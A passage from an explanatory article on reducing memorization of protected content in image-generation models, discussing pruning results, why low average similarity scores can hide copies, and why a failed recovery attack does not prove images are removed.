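*Unconsciously Forget* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy that changes the model itself, using FLUX, another recent model. The software switches off as many parts of the network as it can while keeping the images for 256 neutral prompts close to the originals. With about 10% of the network off, OpenAI's GPT-4o detected protected content in 10% of images for prompts about comic characters, down from 43%. Another model, LLaVA, detected it in 42%, down from 91%.

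Such a large disagreement makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The test also measured whether protected content was recognizable, not whether the model had copied a training image, so a model that could no longer draw a character would do well on it. On general prompts from LAION, the CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.23.

### Why a low similarity score doesn't mean the image is gone

A set of images can have a low average SSCD score even when some of them are copies. Joo and colleagues measured an average of 0.363 on 340 prompts with the milder setting of their method. When they generated images in groups of four, half of the groups contained at least one image that scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a likely copy. A user who requests several versions of a picture could therefore easily receive a likely copy.

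Failing to recover an image isn't good evidence that it is gone from the model, either. The existing attack UnlearnDiffAtk failed on pruned models, but Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered most of the memorized images from the same models by adjusting embeddings.

Someone who downloads the model can run it without the remedies that change padding, attention or guidance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that such remedies are still useful when people can use a model only through a company's service.
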